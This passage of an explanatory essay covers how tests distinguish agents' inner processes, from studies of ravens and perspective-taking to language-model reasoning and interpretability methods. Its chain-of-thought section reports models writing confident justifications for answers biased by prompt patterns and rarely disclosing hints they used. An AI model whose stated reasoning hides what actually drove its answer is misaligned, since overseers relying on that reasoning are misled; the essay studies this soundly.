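Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because it requires the measure to separate every pair of agents that differ in the property. By Moore's argument, no finite test can do this unless the set of candidate agents is limited. For example, counting turns separates the two agents above, but it would miss an agent that chats for longer about difficult complaints and then gives a refund anyway.

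Errors and response times can also help tell agents apart. The round numbers showed which models weren't using the ruler, and response times gave psychologists their evidence for mental rotation. But different processes can produce the same pattern of errors and response times. In 2010, Samson and colleagues showed people a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human-like figure in the middle, and asked how many dots there were. People were slower and less accurate when some of the dots were behind the figure's back. They seemed to be working out what the figure could see, even though the question didn't require it.

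A group that included Heyes then replaced the figure with an arrow, and the effect was just as strong. An arrow can't see, but it draws attention to one side, as a nose or a pair of feet does. The times and errors were evidence that something was interfering with the count, but it took a test designed with a specific rival explanation in mind to show that the interference didn't depend on there being anyone in the picture to see the dots.

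### Ravens, windows and coloured screens

An account of how an agent works can also predict particular failures. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that some animals keep track of where another animal last encountered an object, without understanding beliefs. This would let them predict where a competitor will look for food that someone has moved. It wouldn't let them predict where a competitor will look for food that never existed, because there was no encounter to keep track of. Researchers call a characteristic failure like this a signature limit, and a test for it a signature test.

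An animal with a full understanding of belief should pass such a test, and one with only the limited kind should fail. The test's weakness, in Heyes's view, is that limited understanding is hard to distinguish from a rule about behaviour. Both depend on visible facts about who was near what, so they may have the same limits.

Heyes considers a 2011 experiment by Thomas Bugnyar the best work on the subject since the 1990 chimpanzee study. A raven watched someone bury cheese in two places. One competitor was visible across the enclosure during the first burial and a different one during the second. Later, with one competitor in view, the raven tended to go first to the cheese buried while that competitor was visible. In some trials, a curtain with a window high up let the raven see the competitor but blocked the competitor's view of the burial. The ravens then showed no such preference, so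 they weren't simply going by which bird had been visible.

Heyes names another rival. The sight of a competitor may remind the raven of the place where it last saw cheese buried in that bird's presence. A bird framed by a window looks different from the same bird without a curtain, so the reminder would be weaker after a window trial. To separate the two accounts, Heyes suggests adding trials in which the competitor is at the window and can see the burial:

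| Trial | If ravens track lines of sight | If competitors remind them of places |
|---|---|---|
| No curtain | Preference | Preference |
| Window, view blocked | No preference | No preference |
| Window, view clear | Preference | No preference |

The first two rows describe trials that Bugnyar ran. His results fit both columns.

A raven that tracks lines of sight might still not understand that other birds see. Heyes recommends the goggles test to check for this understanding. The raven first tries looking through two screens, a transparent one with a red border and an opaque one with a blue border. From a distance, the screens look alike except for the colour. Later, the raven watches a competitor that is behind one of the screens while someone buries food. If the raven treats the competitor behind the red screen as the one that knows where the food is, it must have applied its own experience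 of the screens to another bird. It can't have learned this from how competitors behave behind the screens, because it has never seen another bird use them.

Robert Lurz and Josef Perner object that the raven could pass the test with a simpler idea. It might learn that the red screen is transparent, and already know that animals act as if transparent things weren't there. Heyes replies that nobody has independent evidence that animals have such a concept of transparency. This lack of evidence is a good reason to test other rival explanations first, but it doesn't rule this one out, and Heyes accepts that passing would be only a step towards showing that an animal understands seeing. Few researchers have tried the test on animals. A pilot study of chimpanzees found no sign of understanding, but it involved only two or three animals with 16 to 24 trials each.

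### The agent's own explanation

A tester can ask a person how they reached an answer. Erlwanger discovered Benny's rules largely by having him explain his answers, and could then set problems on which those rules would fail. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that such reasoning tends to be faithful. When the model could have answered without it, the text may play no part in producing the answer. Sometimes a written step contains an error but the final answer is still right, because the model has corrected the error without mentioning it.

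Models can also justify answers they reached for other reasons. In an experiment described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right option was always B. When this pattern led models to wrong answers, the models still wrote detailed arguments for those answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20 percent of cases. Even so, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models are more faithful than others, though far from perfect.

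An explanation that reports using a shortcut is much better evidence about whether the model used one than an explanation that doesn't. Suppose a model that uses a hint reports it 20 percent of the time, and a model that doesn't use the hint never reports using it. A report then proves that the model used the hint. But if we start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model used the hint, and it doesn't report doing so, that chance falls only to 44 percent.

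A tester can check whether a model's explanation is faithful by editing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove that this method cannot always distinguish a model that relies on its written reasoning from one that computes its answer separately. If both models respond identically to every edit the tester makes, any detector that uses only those responses must give them the same score. A wider range of edits or an examination of the models' internal states might separate them, but Mohammad and colleagues warn that both kinds of evidence rest on their own assumptions.

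Existing detectors also judge the faithfulness of reasoning inconsistently. Mohammad and colleagues examined 14,996 pieces of reasoning and checked whether detectors gave the same verdict after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase. Over 80 percent of the instability came from random variation between runs, not from the changes. The researchers built a steadier detector, but it gave no verdict in 51 percent of the cases, and combining four runs of an ordinary detector worked almost as well. A single verdict that a model's reasoning is faithful is therefore weak evidence, even setting aside what the detector can't distinguish.

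### Training history

An agent's history can rule out some rival explanations of its correct answers without a new test. If nobody has ever shown a pupil the answer to 23 × 14, the pupil can't be reciting it from memory. But the history has to be complete. Bugnyar's ravens had too few trials to learn much during the experiment, but Heyes points out that they could have learned to go to a remembered place while competing for food each day, and nobody had recorded that competition.

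Even a complete history shows only what an agent had the opportunity to learn. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses models trained to compare two sentences, the same kind of task that McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT were trained on. In some popular datasets, a model can often find the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences, even though the answer should depend on both. Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on this shortcut, so knowing that a dataset contains it isn't enough to tell whether a model uses it. McCoy's hundred copies also shared almost their entire history and still differed on the changed sentences.

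### Looking inside

The philosopher Alex Grzankowski thinks behavioural tests are a poor way to find out whether a language model is intelligent. In 2023, Microsoft researchers adapted tests from psychology and reported that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, replies that such tests work for children and crows because we already know that their brains resemble those of adult humans. This is a version of Konigsberg's point about background knowledge. Grzankowski therefore recommends studying a language model's internal workings directly.

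Inspecting how agents work internally can in principle distinguish those that give the same answers to everything, such as a program that calculates and one that looks up answers in a table. It might also reveal a shortcut before the shortcut causes an error. For this reason, Lee and colleagues argue for treating inspection as a form of evaluation, provided that its claims are falsifiable, can be reproduced by others and predict something new. They rate four common families of methods against these standards, and none clearly meets all three.

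One of their examples shows why researchers who inspect a model's internals still need discriminating tests. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". An investigator finds that one unit in the network causes this choice. In the training texts, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the unit might respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If it responds to men, the model may only be expressing a gender that the text has given. To find out which, the investigator needs a text about a female doctor or a man with another job, because more texts like the training texts won't separate the two explanations.

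Researchers often support a claim about a group of units by showing that switching the group off changes the answer, while switching off random units does not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found twelve units in a small language model that passed this check on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The units carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

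Yavuz studied two-step questions in three other small models. One question, about *The Lion King*, requires the model to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Copying the values of twelve units from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" made the model prefer "Simba". This kind of switch worked for 28 of 32 questions. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no units in common could each produce the switch alone, so neither group was the only cause of the answer.

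Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. Larger networks had even more. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so networks that do many things may be less ambiguous. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

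Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Rival explanations would then matter only if they made different predictions, and the evidence on whether they do in larger models is mixed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that swapping in equivalent examples can lead investigators to a substantially different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that such circuits were interchangeable in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, despite their different structure. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also compared circuits that came from different but defensible choices of method, and found that its circuits were not interchangeable.

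A user who wants to know whether an agent is competent does not need to choose between two explanations that predict the same answers in every condition where the agent will be used. If the explanations predict different answers in any of those conditions, the user can test the agent in that condition.
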